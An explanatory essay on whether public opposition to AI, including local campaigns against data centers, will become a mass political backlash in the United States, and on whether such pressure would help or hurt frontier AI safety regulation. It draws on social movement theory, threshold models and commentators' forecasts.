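# Will there be a mass political backlash against AI, and what would it do to safety regulation?

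## What counts as a mass backlash, and why its start is hard to predict

A political backlash against artificial intelligence (AI) is public opposition to the technology, or to the companies that build it, that is strong enough to change what parties promise or what governments do. Many people in the United States and other rich countries tell pollsters that AI worries them. During 2025 and 2026, some Americans also organized to stop data centers, the large buildings that house the computers AI systems run on. Observers disagree about whether this will grow into a national movement and how such a movement would affect safety regulation. Safety regulation here means rules that aim to stop AI systems from causing serious harm, such as requirements for testing, incident reporting and outside audits, and limits on training.

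People disagree partly because they use "backlash" for things as different as a bad poll, a county meeting full of angry residents and a party that campaigns against the AI industry. We can divide backlash into four stages, each with a test that an outsider could check.

| Stage | What it means | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Unease | People report negative or worried views of AI when someone asks, and do not act on them | In several national polls with neutral wording, more adults are negative than positive |
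| Salience | AI weighs with people unprompted, above all when they vote | In several surveys running, at least 5 percent of adults name AI in answer to an open question about the country's most important problem |
| Organized opposition | Groups meet, raise money, recruit and make demands over time | Named groups in several states put specific demands to a company or public body and are still active a year later |
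| Mass backlash | Organized opposition goes national, draws in people with no prior interest in the subject and changes politics | Groups are active in most regions, many members are new to the subject, and a major party or a government changes its position under their pressure |

The 5 percent threshold is a judgment call, and a stricter observer could set it at 10 percent. Using an open-ended question matters more than the exact threshold, because a list that includes AI prompts respondents to think of it.

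By December 2026 the United States had met the test for unease, and the campaigns against data centers had met the test for organized opposition. The country had not clearly met the tests for salience or mass backlash.

### What a grievance needs before people organize

The American case suggests that the stages need not come in order. Unease can also last for decades without leading to anything, and sociologists have spent about fifty years trying to explain why.

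Earlier scholars explained protest mainly by how aggrieved people were. McCarthy and Zald departed from this view in *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements* (1977), citing several studies that had found little or no link between deprivation and willingness to protest. They were willing to assume that every society always contains enough discontent to supply a movement. If so, discontent cannot explain why one movement appears and another does not. The difference comes from resources, chiefly money and labor, and from the networks people already belong to. This argument builds on a problem that the economist Mancur Olson had described. If a campaign wins cleaner air, people who stayed at home breathe it too, so few people will give their own time and money to the campaign unprompted. Someone has to make campaigning easier or reward those who do it, and that takes organization.

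Their example is Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans. The elderly no doubt needed money for medical care. But groups of senior citizens formed to lobby for the program only after the bill was before Congress and the American Medical Association, the doctors' lobby, had claimed that the elderly were not complaining. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions, had created the lobbying group that organized them. So a long-standing grievance became a movement when an existing organization could use one.

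The claim that grievances are secondary is easy to overstate. Somma (2023), in *Resource Mobilization and Political Process Theories in Latin America*, objects that it doesn't fit the history of Latin America, where poverty and repression drove people to act. He adds that the theory's founders had in mind a rich democracy with many voluntary associations and a mass media that would spread complaints. The United States fits that description well enough, so the objection has less force there. Somma also reports survey evidence that Latin Americans with more ties to organizations protest more, as do those who use the internet for politics. So organization still matters, but people can probably start a movement with less of it than they needed in 1977.

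Protesters' resources do little where nobody in power will give way. Sociologists call the openings that a political system offers "political opportunity". *Protest and Political Opportunities* (Meyer, 2004) traces the idea to Peter Eisinger's 1973 study of why some American cities had riots over race and poverty in the late 1960s. He found that riots were most likely where city government was partly open to citizens and partly closed, because open cities gave people easier ways to be heard and closed ones discouraged or repressed protest. Doug McAdam applied the idea to the civil rights movement, arguing that it took off after the cotton economy had collapsed, Black Southerners had moved to Northern cities where their votes counted, lynchings had declined and the Supreme Court had ruled against segregated schools. Sidney Tarrow found a sequence in Italy's protests between 1965 and 1975,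 in which government openings made protest easier, one group's protest encouraged others, and violence later gave the state grounds for repression.

These histories are persuasive, but an analyst who knows how events ended can nearly always find an opening that came before. Meyer found relatively few studies that tested the theory against rival theories, and their results were mixed. For AI, it is safer to ask the narrower question of whether opponents can block or sway a specific decision, such as a building permit. They mostly cannot do this with a training run inside a private company.

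McAdam (1999), in *Revisiting the U.S. Civil Rights Movement*, later amended the theory in two ways that bear on AI. First, threats, as well as political openings, can start a movement, especially in democracies, where people expect the state to respond. Second, neither a threat nor an opening starts a movement until enough people see it as one. At a minimum, they must feel aggrieved and hope that acting together will help.

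Sociologists use the term "framing" for producing that shared view. *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000) divides the work into naming a problem and who is to blame for it, proposing a remedy, and giving people a reason to join in. Assigning blame often goes wrong. In one study the paper reviews, Dutch farmers held the European Union responsible for their troubles but were angry at their own government. Peace groups in the 1980s quarreled over whether the nuclear threat came from the arms industry, capitalism, runaway technology or the superpowers. The more these peace activists stressed how grave and urgent the danger was, the less they believed they could do anything about it. Campaigners who warn of catastrophe from AI face the same problem. The peace activists got around it by appealing to duty.

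*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI and argues that public reactions will depend on how people interpret the technology as well as on what it does to them. The paper criticizes well-known scenarios of gradual AI catastrophe for depicting a society that slides toward disaster without meaningful opposition. Its historical analogies are a good reason to expect some kind of conflict, but they are not enough to predict its scale or timing.

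### Three kinds of AI rule

Some of the research that Benford and Snow review suggests that how a movement explains the cause of a problem narrows the remedies it will consider. This has unusual consequences for AI because governments can regulate it in three largely separate ways.

- **Rules about buildings** settle where data centers may stand, how much power and water they may draw and who pays for the grid. A moratorium, a temporary legal halt on new construction, belongs here. Local boards, utility regulators and state legislatures make most of these decisions.
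- **Rules about uses** govern what people and firms may do with AI, for instance in hiring, in classrooms or in chatbots for children.
- **Safety regulation of frontier AI** applies to the most capable models of the day, which a handful of companies build, and covers how those companies train, test and release them.

Someone who blames AI for a higher electricity bill will want limits on data centers, while someone whose employer used software to reject job applicants will want rules on how AI is used. Either demand can be fully met without changing frontier safety. A county that refuses a data center permit does not change how a company tests its models, and the company may build in the next county. But an audit law for frontier models does not lower electricity bills, so it may do nothing to calm the people who packed the county meeting.

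### The issue-attention cycle

If alarm does spread, it may not last. Downs (1972) argued in *Up and Down with Ecology* that American attention to most domestic problems moves through a cycle that has little to do with changes in the problems themselves. At first only experts and interest groups worry. Then one or more dramatic events alarm the public, which is also confident that the country can fix the problem quickly. After that, people learn what they would have to give up to fix the problem, and that many of them benefit from what causes it, as millions of commuters benefit from the cars that cause smog. Some get discouraged, some avoid thinking about it, others get bored, and attention shifts to a newer issue. The old issue still gets more attention than it did before the alarm, and interest in it occasionally revives.

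Downs expected the public to lose interest only in certain problems. These tend to hurt a minority, usually under 15 percent of the population, and to result from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few. They are also not exciting to watch, or have stopped being so. AI probably meets the first two conditions now, but it fits the third poorly because the industry keeps producing news. If job losses ever reached a large part of the workforce, most people would have a direct reason to keep paying attention, and Downs's argument that the public gets bored would be much weaker.

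Downs described the cycle from observation, without measuring it. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested for it using 2,071 changes to the structure of the US federal government between March 1933 and July 1982, counting organizations created, replaced or abolished. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. Activity fell afterwards, but in the five areas where Peters and Hogwood made the comparison, it averaged 66 percent higher after the peak decade than before. Five areas are few, one of them is defense, which peaked during the Second World War, and reorganizing agencies is only a rough sign of political attention. Still, the result agrees with Downs's remark that programs created during an alarm usually outlive it. Peters and Hogwood also found that reorganization peaked together with public concern or just after it. A fairly brief alarm about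 AI could therefore leave lasting rules, good or bad, and those rules would depend heavily on the proposals available at the time.

### The threshold model

Downs's dramatic events are examples of a trigger, an event or change after which unease turns into organized opposition within months or a few years. But similar events often lead to no such opposition. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) showed how outcomes can differ in this way even between groups of people whose wishes are almost the same.

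The model deals with yes-or-no choices, such as whether to join a riot or a strike, that become easier or more attractive as others join. A person's threshold is the share of the group that he or she must see join first. In a crowd of 100 people, for example, one person might have a threshold of 0%, another 1%, another 2% and so on up to 99%. The person with the 0% threshold breaks a window, which is enough for the person with the 1% threshold to join. Those two are enough for the person with the 2% threshold, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

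If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the first rioter still breaks the window, but nobody is willing to be second, and the riot ends with one rioter. The two crowds differ only by one point in one person's threshold, but Granovetter remarks that a newspaper would describe the first as a mob of radicals and the second as a lone troublemaker among solid citizens.

In general, let $F(x)$ be the share of people whose threshold is $x$ or lower, and $r(t)$ the share who have joined by time $t$. Then

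$$r(t+1) = F(r(t)),$$

and the process stops when it reaches a level where $F(r) = r$. In the altered crowd that happens at once, because only 1 percent of the people have a threshold of 1 percent or less.

An even spread of thresholds is artificial, but a bell curve gives equally odd results. Granovetter held the average threshold at 25 and varied only the spread around it, measured by the standard deviation. As the standard deviation rose toward 12.2, the final number of rioters rose gradually to about six. Just above 12.2, the number jumped to nearly 100, although the average person was no more willing to riot.

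Chance can also produce different outcomes in two towns with the same population. Granovetter imagined crowds of 100 people gathered at random from a large city where thresholds are evenly spread. About 37 percent of these crowds contain nobody with threshold 0, so nothing happens. Another 14 percent contain one person with threshold 0 and nobody with threshold 1, so only that person riots. About half the crowds therefore produce at most one rioter, and looking for a local cause would not explain why they differ from the others.

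The economist Timur Kuran added that people who expect disapproval or punishment may hide their views, or profess the opposite, until enough others have spoken. He calls this preference falsification. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) lists it among the explanations scholars have offered for why the Iranian revolution and the Soviet collapse were such surprises. It applies only partly to AI, because Americans risk little by telling a pollster that they dislike AI and so probably don't hide their unease. Concealment seems more likely among people with something to lose, such as employees of technology companies or politicians who want those companies' donations.

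Macy and Evtushenko also found that small errors often make the outcome of Granovetter's model easier to predict. Granovetter assumed that people follow their thresholds exactly, but Macy and Evtushenko let them err slightly, about 3 percent of the time on average. In the bell-curve crowd with a standard deviation of 12.2, only a quarter of the simulated cascades with exact thresholds reached nearly everyone. With small errors, practically all of them did within 25 rounds, because eventually somebody acted before their threshold was reached, which brought others to theirs. A group of 1,000 needed only ten rounds. So in a large population that is keen to act, a missing second rioter may not matter much in the end. Where people are less keen, the same errors sometimes start a cascade that would otherwise have had no instigator, and the outcome stays uncertain. In these simulations everybody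 can see what everybody else is doing, and a round does not correspond to any particular length of time.

### What a forecaster can measure

Most of the conditions for a backlash can be observed. Polls measure how uneasy people are about AI and how much the issue matters to them. Researchers can also count groups, members and donations, list the decisions that opponents could block, and watch whether people who dislike AI for different reasons begin to blame the same culprit. This evidence helps in estimating how far a protest could spread once it began, but it is of very little use in predicting the date. That depends on who happens to act first and on how many others each person would need to see protesting before joining in, which people may not know about themselves. It is therefore better to forecast the probability of a backlash over several years and revise it as the conditions change.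 A quiet year should lower that probability only a little, because Granovetter's threshold model shows that a crowd can stay quiet even when a change in one person's threshold would be enough to produce a riot.

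## Three forecasts: it will grow, it will fade, or a politician will take it over

Commentators who forecast the politics of AI mostly expect one of three things. Some think opposition will grow as AI disrupts more lives. Others think it will fade, or will fail to stop anything, as earlier resistance to machines did. Others expect a politician to take over the opposition and make it more radical. These views can overlap, since a movement might grow because a politician leads it and still not stop the technology.

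### It will grow

Chris McGuire, in *The Coming AI Backlash*, makes the boldest forecast. He works at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign policy institute, and predicts that AI policy "will be the most important issue" of the 2028 presidential election. He grants that most Americans will find this absurd. AI counted for nothing in the 2024 election, and it was missing from Gallup's list of the most important issues when he wrote. His argument runs roughly as follows:

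1. The abilities of the best AI models double about every four months.
2. More capable models will take jobs, help hackers and makers of dangerous viruses, and let the government monitor citizens cheaply.
3. These disruptions will "become personal to voters" before the 2028 election.
4. Americans already dislike AI, so the people it hurts will turn against it and demand action.
5. Washington's near-total lack of AI regulation cannot survive that pressure.
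6. Therefore AI will dominate the 2028 election.

The argument depends most on AI disrupting voters' own lives before the election. McGuire's forecast that models will be 250 times more capable by then presumably assumes that capability doubles every four months for 32 months, since eight doublings give $2^8 = 256$. But that figure doesn't measure how many people will be laid off. Firms have to reorganize work around a new tool before they can lay off workers, and voters then have to conclude that AI was the reason.

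Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, an essay from May 2026, accepts that job losses would set off a backlash but denies that one has begun. It argues that people are anxious, but that a backlash also needs concrete demands for punitive policies. The trigger, it argues, would be a two-percentage-point rise in unemployment together with a clear public story that AI is to blame. The essay admits that the number is arbitrary but supports it with recent estimates, which suggest that the president's party loses about one point of the vote for each extra point of unemployment. A loss of two points would have been enough to defeat Donald Trump in 2024.

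That trigger may be far off. Economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected unemployment of around 5 percent, and only 6 percent in 2030 even if AI advances rapidly. If their forecasts and the two-point threshold are both right, the part of McGuire's forecast that rests on jobs will probably fail.

However, the national unemployment rate may be the wrong thing to watch. The essay cites research by Stephen Ansolabehere, Marc Meredith and Erik Snowberg, who found that voters judge the economy by how people like themselves are doing. Someone with a secure job may turn against AI because their daughter can't find a first job. Layoffs among programmers and new graduates could therefore change many votes while barely raising the national rate.

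In *AI populism's warning shots* (2026), Jasmine Sun gives a reason to expect the backlash to grow even without mass layoffs. She wrote in April, days after attackers had twice targeted the home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. In Indiana, somebody had fired 13 shots at the home of a councilman who had approved a data center. Sun defines AI populism as a worldview in which AI is "an elite political project to be resisted", something billionaires make and push on an unwilling public. People who hold this view may well find ChatGPT useful and still oppose AI, because they object to what it is doing to society and to the people in charge of it.

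On this account, much of the anger already exists. Young Americans who feel that the economy has no place for them now hear that AI is the reason they cannot get a job. Politicians and interest groups also cite AI as a reason for policies they already wanted, as Senator Bernie Sanders does with public health insurance for all. Sun's forecast depends on people who are angry at elites blaming AI and continuing to blame it, which is far from certain. She compares AI executives to the health insurance executive whose killing many disillusioned young people thought justified, but people who shifted their anger from insurers to AI companies could shift it again. She also wrote that AI was gaining salience faster than any other issue. But an issue can gain salience quickly when it starts with almost none, and Free Systems noted that AI was still outside Americans' top 20 issues in May.

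The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The growing AI backlash*, also expects AI to be a major factor in 2028, but for nearly the opposite reason to McGuire's. Marcus thinks generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, has done more harm than good outside coding and a few other uses. His long list of harms includes fraud, fake pornography, damage to education and unwanted data centers. He blames unreliable tools and the lack of regulation. If models become more reliable, some of his complaints will weaken, but employers will be able to give the models more work, which strengthens McGuire's case. Because the backlash could grow in several ways, the growth forecast is more robust than any one argument for it.

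By June 2026 The Economist had put the idea on its cover, with *The AI backlash is only getting started* (2026). The technology newsletter Platformer described the cover as showing a robot with a spear through its head. In September the Bloomberg columnist Adrian Wooldridge predicted in *AI Is the Greatest Grievance Machine Ever* (2026) that there would be rebellions on an unprecedented scale unless governments and companies handle the change well.

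In *A Populist Backlash Over AI is Brewing in America*, Rebecca Lissner (2026) expects job loss to become the next big fight after data centers. In late 2025 she convened more than 300 Americans from 29 states to ask them about foreign policy, and found that they wanted to discuss AI. This is some evidence of what people bring up unprompted, but they were not a random sample, and AI is likely to come up in a conversation about the country's future.

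A skeptic can accept that people are angry and still deny that they are angry about AI. Matthew Yglesias (2026), in *I'm not convinced the "A.I. backlash" is real*, argued in February that opponents of data centers worry about local effects rather than AI. If so, quieter buildings and lower electricity bills might end the protests. A common reply is that most opponents don't live near a data center. Osmonbekov (2026), in *'Clearly, people hate data centers'*, puts the share who do at only 8 percent. But this is limited evidence that they object to AI itself, because supporters may be no more likely to live near one, and people far away can still pay for the power lines.

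Opponents' comments in focus groups are better evidence. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports that participants called data centers "soulless" and wondered whether they would expand surveillance. The Republican pollster Brent Buchanan, who heard these comments, found that explaining how data centers support GPS and Netflix persuaded few participants, who replied that those services already worked. Yglesias is probably right about some opponents, but others clearly object to more than noise and water use.

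### It will fade or fail

Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* begins in Venice in the 1470s. Filippo de Strata, a monk and scribe, complained to the city's ruler about the printing press. As a monk he feared that cheap books would corrupt young girls, and as a scribe he feared for his income. The ruler ignored him. People object to AI today on similar grounds, and the essay expects them to do no better. Grady and Castro (2023), in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, supply a companion argument about how moral alarm ends. Together the two make this case:

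1. A new technology threatens some workers' jobs and gives most other people cheaper or better goods.
2. Skilled workers with a public voice complain loudest, so opposition looks larger than it is.
3. The winners far outnumber the losers and gain enough to ignore them.
4. Everyone else's alarm wears off as the technology becomes familiar.
5. Therefore the backlash will be "noisy, full of drama and ultimately fruitless".

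Transformer's argument depends mostly on the winners outnumbering the losers. In its example, if AI does the work junior lawyers used to do, law students suffer, but most people pay lower legal fees. The essay describes the same pattern with the Luddites, the English machine breakers of the 1810s, who never had more than a few thousand active members when perhaps a million people worked in textiles.

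Voters act on whether they expect to benefit from AI themselves, however many winners economists count. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, told The Atlantic that many Americans doubt they will, judging by the past 20 years of technology (*The AI Backlash Could Get Very Ugly*, 2026). A family that saves money on a will may not credit AI, while a graduate without a job can easily blame it. The forecast that the backlash will fade therefore depends on people seeing gains fairly soon.

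Transformer also concedes that AI threatens lawyers, doctors, accountants and writers, who make up a far larger share of the population than such groups did in the past. They also have unusual influence over politics and the media, whereas the Luddites had little say in Parliament. A reader who replied to the essay added that displaced workers used to find jobs in new industries, but AI may be able to do that work too.

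The reply about political power is the stronger of these points, though it may not lead to a mass backlash. Professionals can often protect themselves without one. A bar association, for example, can lobby for rules on who may give legal advice. The result could be many rules about particular uses of AI and very little popular protest. Nobody yet knows whether displaced workers will have nowhere to go. Free Systems found hardly any sign of AI in the employment figures in May 2026. Recent graduates had slightly higher unemployment than workers in general, but that gap opened in late 2018, four years before ChatGPT came out.

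Transformer's evidence also doesn't show that no mass backlash will come. The evidence is that hardly any group of workers has ever blocked a new technology for good, but a mass backlash can change laws without doing that. Workers could win severance pay and a ban on automated firing while failing to stop AI from spreading through every office. The essay ends with the claim that larger savings in labor tend to meet more serious barriers. If AI replaces as many workers as its makers predict, that claim fits the growth forecast better than the essay's title does.

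The forecast that fear of AI will fade as people get used to it has done badly so far. Grady and Castro advised governments in May 2023 to hold off on new AI laws until the panic had passed. According to a version republished by the Genetic Literacy Project, people try the new tool, see that the alarmists exaggerated, and stop worrying, and the media then slowly lose interest. Three years later, Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) cited YouGov polling in which negative views of AI had risen from 34 percent to just over 50 percent.

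Regular use does not seem to remove the worry either. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 48 percent of people who use AI every day said they were worried about it. In Gallup figures that Weinberg collected, the share of Generation Z using AI at least rarely rose only from 79 to 81 percent between 2025 and 2026, while the share angry about it rose from 22 to 31 percent. Something other than an influx of new users must explain the increase in anger.

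A better case for expecting the backlash to fade would draw on Downs, since people can keep disliking AI but stop paying attention to it. Many may also just avoid it. In April, Fortune (2026) reported on a survey of 3,750 executives and employees in 14 countries, in which more than 54 percent of workers had bypassed their company's AI tools in the past month and done the work by hand. Fortune judged this resistance real but thought it would not slow AI down. That seems fair, because people who can quietly ignore a chatbot don't need to take political action against it.

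In a Pew survey, American adults expected, by a wide margin, that AI would be bad for society. The economist Paul Krugman cites the survey in *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?* to rebut some in the industry who prefer to think that the critics are a vocal minority. They are wrong about how many people dislike AI, but closer to right about how strongly people feel, since few people yet vote on the issue.

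### A politician will take it over

Political entrepreneurs are politicians or organizers who build a following by taking up a grievance that existing parties neglect. Artificial Futures' *Artificial Debates* predicts that one of them will find AI. Its author, who comes from Hungary and has seen populism there, thinks that most writing about the backlash is naive. That writing imagines worried citizens asking for sensible rules, which sensible officials then provide. The essay expects something harsher:

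1. Many voters fear AI, distrust the companies that make it and have no political movement that speaks for them.
2. Issues like this become mainstream when politicians see an opportunity in them, and do not get there by themselves.
3. Radical messages beat moderate ones. A promise to stop the people who are taking your job beats a well-designed retraining program.
4. Nobody has made a public case for AI, so nobody can answer a populist who asks "why are we building it".
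5. Therefore an opportunistic politician will build a professional movement that demands a ban.

The second premise is close to McCarthy and Zald's view that discontent does little until someone organizes it. As evidence of discontent, the essay cites a British survey that sorted nearly 3,000 adults into groups by attitude. Two of the most worried groups, Alarmed Populists and Disengaged Traditionalists, made up 45 percent of the population. The essay predicts that they will mobilize as soon as a movement appears, but that timeline is too short. Its own example of a radical ban is Prohibition, which came after Americans had been organizing temperance societies for about a century.

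The author thinks the lack of a public case for AI is the most important reason. But the forecast depends at least as much on radical messages beating moderate ones. If they don't, politicians would still take up AI but would offer something milder than a ban. The essay's example, Trump's promise to build a wall, was a success, but radical slogans that lost tend to be forgotten. Lissner notes that when Sanders proposed a national moratorium on data centers, he failed to win over his fellow progressives. In August 2026, Osmonbekov reports, the governor of Texas ordered closer scrutiny of data centers that want to connect to the grid, and the governor of Pennsylvania removed them from a fast-track permit program. Both men were running for reelection, and both responded to voters with fairly moderate measures rather than promising a ban.

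The claim that nobody has made a public case for AI is mostly fair. Facebook and Twitter told the public early on that they would connect people and spread democracy. AI companies have talked mainly to investors, recruits and officials, often about how many jobs their products would replace. Sun points out that Sanders built a viral video largely from clips of AI executives speaking. The essay therefore recommends that people start arguing for AI now, using everyday examples of how it helps them. Buchanan's focus groups give reason to doubt that this would work, since participants had heard the case for data centers and didn't care. Better arguments will not help much if people distrust whoever is making them.

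Established politicians have already begun to compete for the issue. In November 2025 The New Republic's *Wedge Issues* urged Democrats to run against AI billionaires. *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) reports a count of posts and press releases by 21 Democrats who might run for president. Their mentions of technology on the social network X nearly quadrupled between January and mid-October 2026. The count covers all technology, including phone bans in schools, and a group that campaigns for technology regulation commissioned it. Still, the rise is large, and it makes an outsider's job harder because the parties no longer neglect the grievance. In the United States, a radical is now more likely to take up AI in a party primary than to build a new movement around it.

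Opposition to AI might also spread less widely if one party takes it over. In the Rutgers survey, 56 percent of Democrats and 45 percent of Republicans were confident in late 2024 that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, 44 percent of Democrats and 56 percent of Republicans were. If opposing AI becomes a Democratic cause, some Republicans may warm to AI for that reason alone. However, majorities of both parties still wanted strict regulation, so the partisan split has not yet extended to regulation.

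Campaign money gives politicians a reason not to oppose AI. Leading the Future, a political fund, reportedly began with $50 million each from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Brookings describes the industry's spending as a response to the risk that the local campaigns against data centers will shape national AI policy. A candidate who wants to ban AI can expect well-funded opponents, which might deter a cautious politician but appeal to a populist.

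### The questions of fact that divide the forecasts

Much of this dispute comes down to four questions that evidence can help answer.

| Question | It will grow | It will fade or fail | A politician will take it over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does lost work mobilize people? | Yes, including friends and relatives of those who lose it | Only the workers directly hit, and they lose | Yes, once somebody tells them whom to blame |
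| Do accidents or frightening warnings mobilize people? | Yes, because many are already uneasy | Briefly | They give a politician an opening |
| Can opponents block anything that matters? | Yes, beginning with data centers | Not for long | Not yet, but winning office would let them |
| Does dislike of AI decide votes? | It will by 2028 | No | It will once a candidate makes AI the issue |

Sun quotes the economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey on lost work. Frey argues that attitudes to a technology follow its effect on people's incomes. The telescope let astronomers do something new and put few people out of work, while the power loom replaced hand-loom weavers, who fought it. If Frey is right, the backlash depends on how often AI replaces workers instead of helping them. His argument is somewhat at odds with Sun's own definition, in which people resist AI whether or not it is useful to them.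 By that definition, someone who has kept a job and likes ChatGPT may still be furious, though Frey's argument implies they should be calm.

Accidents are harder to judge because AI has not yet had a disaster that everybody recognizes as one, but the public response to warnings offers some evidence. A warning of AI catastrophe spread widely in September 2026 when earlier ones had not. Fortune (2026) attributes the difference to a public backlash that did not yet exist when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton quit his job to speak out in May 2023. This is plausible, but the explanation came after the event, and a better messenger or luck could also account for the difference. If Fortune's explanation is right, the same accident would have a much larger effect now than three years ago.

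Building permits give opponents a decision they can block. Opposition delayed or blocked at least 75 data center projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to an analysis that Platformer cites. But a delay in one county may only move the project elsewhere. OpenAI, for instance, secured about 8 gigawatts of computing capacity in Ohio in August, the same month Altman conceded that people hate data centers. Sun's friends in the industry call moratoriums pointless because developers can build elsewhere. She replies that people with no other influence over AI will use whatever leverage they have, which explains why they protest but does not make the protest effective.

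The evidence on votes is mixed. In November 2026 the side opposing data centers won 40 of 41 local ballot contests, Mills reports, yet when Buchanan's firm asked people what had driven their vote, AI came last at 1 percent. These results can both be true, because people voting on a ballot measure decide only about data centers, while people voting for a governor or senator also consider prices, health care and the candidate's character. According to The New Republic, the issue has already hurt one politician, the president of Utah's state senate, who lost a Republican primary in June amid opposition to data centers. When Buchanan asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents also put AI companies and data centers beside health insurers and drug companies. Voters would apparently welcome a politician acting against AI, but few would yet punish one who did nothing.

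## Would mass pressure improve or damage safety rules? The competing arguments

A politician who decides to act against AI companies still has to choose how, and the angriest voters may not be asking for tests or audits. People who want stricter safety rules therefore disagree about whether a mass movement would help. Some think the rules will stay weak until politicians fear voters. Others think a movement would demand the wrong rules and discredit the experts who could write better ones.

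### Experts without voters

For years, people who worried about catastrophic AI mostly tried to persuade officials and executives in private, and for a while it worked. In *No more neutral experts*, the writer Anton Leicht recalls that Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, repeatedly met prominent safety advocates. Those meetings led to a government institute that evaluates AI models and an international summit that produced safety commitments.

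But these gains depended on who held office. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* notes that the Trump administration rescinded President Biden's 2023 order on AI, and that the European Union was preparing to weaken and delay its AI Act. Companies changed their positions too. Sam Altman told Congress in 2023 that regulation was essential, but AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* reports that within fifteen months he was lobbying against a minor safety provision.

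In a report for Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest, Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel (2025) concluded that most advocacy had been slow, led by experts and cut off from public energy. The report, *AI is on the march. Is the AI safety movement ready?*, argued that a social movement could push companies and governments to be as cautious as the public wants. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research center that had concentrated on government policy, came to a similar view in the institute's *Facing a changing industry, AI activists rethink their strategy*. She now thinks policy work will fail unless people build grassroots power.

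Safety campaigners have little hope of outspending the industry. Leading the Future claims to have raised $140 million, while PauseAI, a group that wants an international treaty to halt development of the most advanced AI, has run for three years on less than $600,000. Its organizers hope to offer politicians votes instead. Da Rui and Fournes, in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, describe a conference in Brussels in February 2026 at which Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with them but asked for more public support. They think many politicians are in her position. A good briefing may convince legislators, but acting on it means fighting an industry that their own government is courting, and their constituents write to them about other things. Six months of letters about AI would make acting less politically risky.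 The letters needn't be well written, because experts make the argument and the letters only have to show that voters care.

The online discussion of *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* includes a similar story about one of PauseAI's Australian volunteers. At the volunteer's first meeting with a politician's staff, the staff claimed that no constituent had ever raised AI with them. One office is weak evidence, but we would expect this response if many people are uneasy about AI and few of them act on it.

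Darrell West expects public pressure to build with less help from organizers. In Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025), he argues that cars, television and the internet all went through the same cycle. Advocates promoted the benefits, problems piled up, the public called on the government to intervene, and policymakers usually responded with new rules. West doesn't measure how often this happens. He also leaves open whether the rules were good, which matters more here than whether they were adopted.

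In *Where is the AI safety movement?* (Waging Nonviolence, 2025), Social Change Lab argues that trigger events mostly amplify movements that already exist. If so, an AI disaster would help whichever groups had organized beforehand, and safety advocates who started afterwards would probably be too late.

The AI safety movement is still small. PauseAI's largest protest drew 300 people. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) therefore urges safety advocates to join forces with people who worry about jobs, surveillance, children and data centers. Alex McCoy, who organizes on the left for the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that organized groups will shape what it passes. If voters are going to be angry anyway, McCoy's argument requires only that safety advocates represent them better than whoever would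 otherwise do it.

### Leicht's case against building a movement

Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025) argues that a popular movement would probably do more harm than good. He objects to advocates and their funders deliberately creating a movement, not to the public having opinions about AI, but most of his reasons would apply equally to an unplanned backlash.

Leicht first argues that AI policy goes out of date quickly. Companies find new ways to make models more capable, Chinese developers catch up or fall behind, and the best place to apply a rule changes. He thinks a movement would be close to useless by now if it had been built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, or around rules for every model trained with more than about $10^{25}$ calculations. Experts can drop an outdated demand quickly, but a movement finds this much harder,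 because people joined to win that demand and may see a change as betrayal. He cites the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united people with very different complaints behind one demand but, in his view, could not move them to another.

The British example is shaky, since Nigel Farage has won over many of the same voters with a later campaign about immigration. But PauseAI's organizers accept the general point. Da Rui and Fournes write that a movement "needs one clear, defensible demand", and they chose a pause because it is simple enough to organize around. They leave most of the drafting to policy groups and say they would switch if a better way to prevent catastrophe emerged. A demand for a pause should take longer to become outdated than one based on a number, although someone would still have to define which models the pause covers.

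Experts write rules that go out of date too. Biden's order, which did not result from a mass movement, set reporting requirements for models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, consider the order outdated almost as soon as it took effect. A movement could avoid this problem by demanding a regulator with the power to revise its own thresholds, but that demand is hard to put in a slogan.

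Campaigners also need a way to tell whether they are winning. Road safety campaigners can count deaths, and if seat belts stop helping they can move on to speed limits without abandoning their cause, but nobody can measure whether the risk of human extinction is falling. Leicht adds that some apparent victories could make things worse, for instance if a company stopped releasing its best models and used them only internally. A movement that can't measure its progress may keep fighting for a policy long after the policy has stopped being useful.

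This objection is the hardest to answer. Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote the Social Change Lab report, told Transformer that the climate movement's many groups hold together because they all want to slow global heating. She wasn't sure that groups concerned about AI could ever agree on a comparable goal. They could measure the share of new frontier models that outsiders test before release, which would at least show whether companies were following a rule, but not whether the rule worked. The number of reported accidents would be a worse measure, because it would rise if companies became more honest about reporting them.

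Leicht also worries that more popular causes will take over the movement. Arguments about losing control of AI have not drawn mass protests, so organizers will have to recruit people who are angry about jobs, inequality, the environment or technology companies in general, and those people will then decide what the movement asks for. This pressure already exists at PauseAI, where one of the Australian directors estimated that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI. The director said the group still keeps its message to politicians on extinction.

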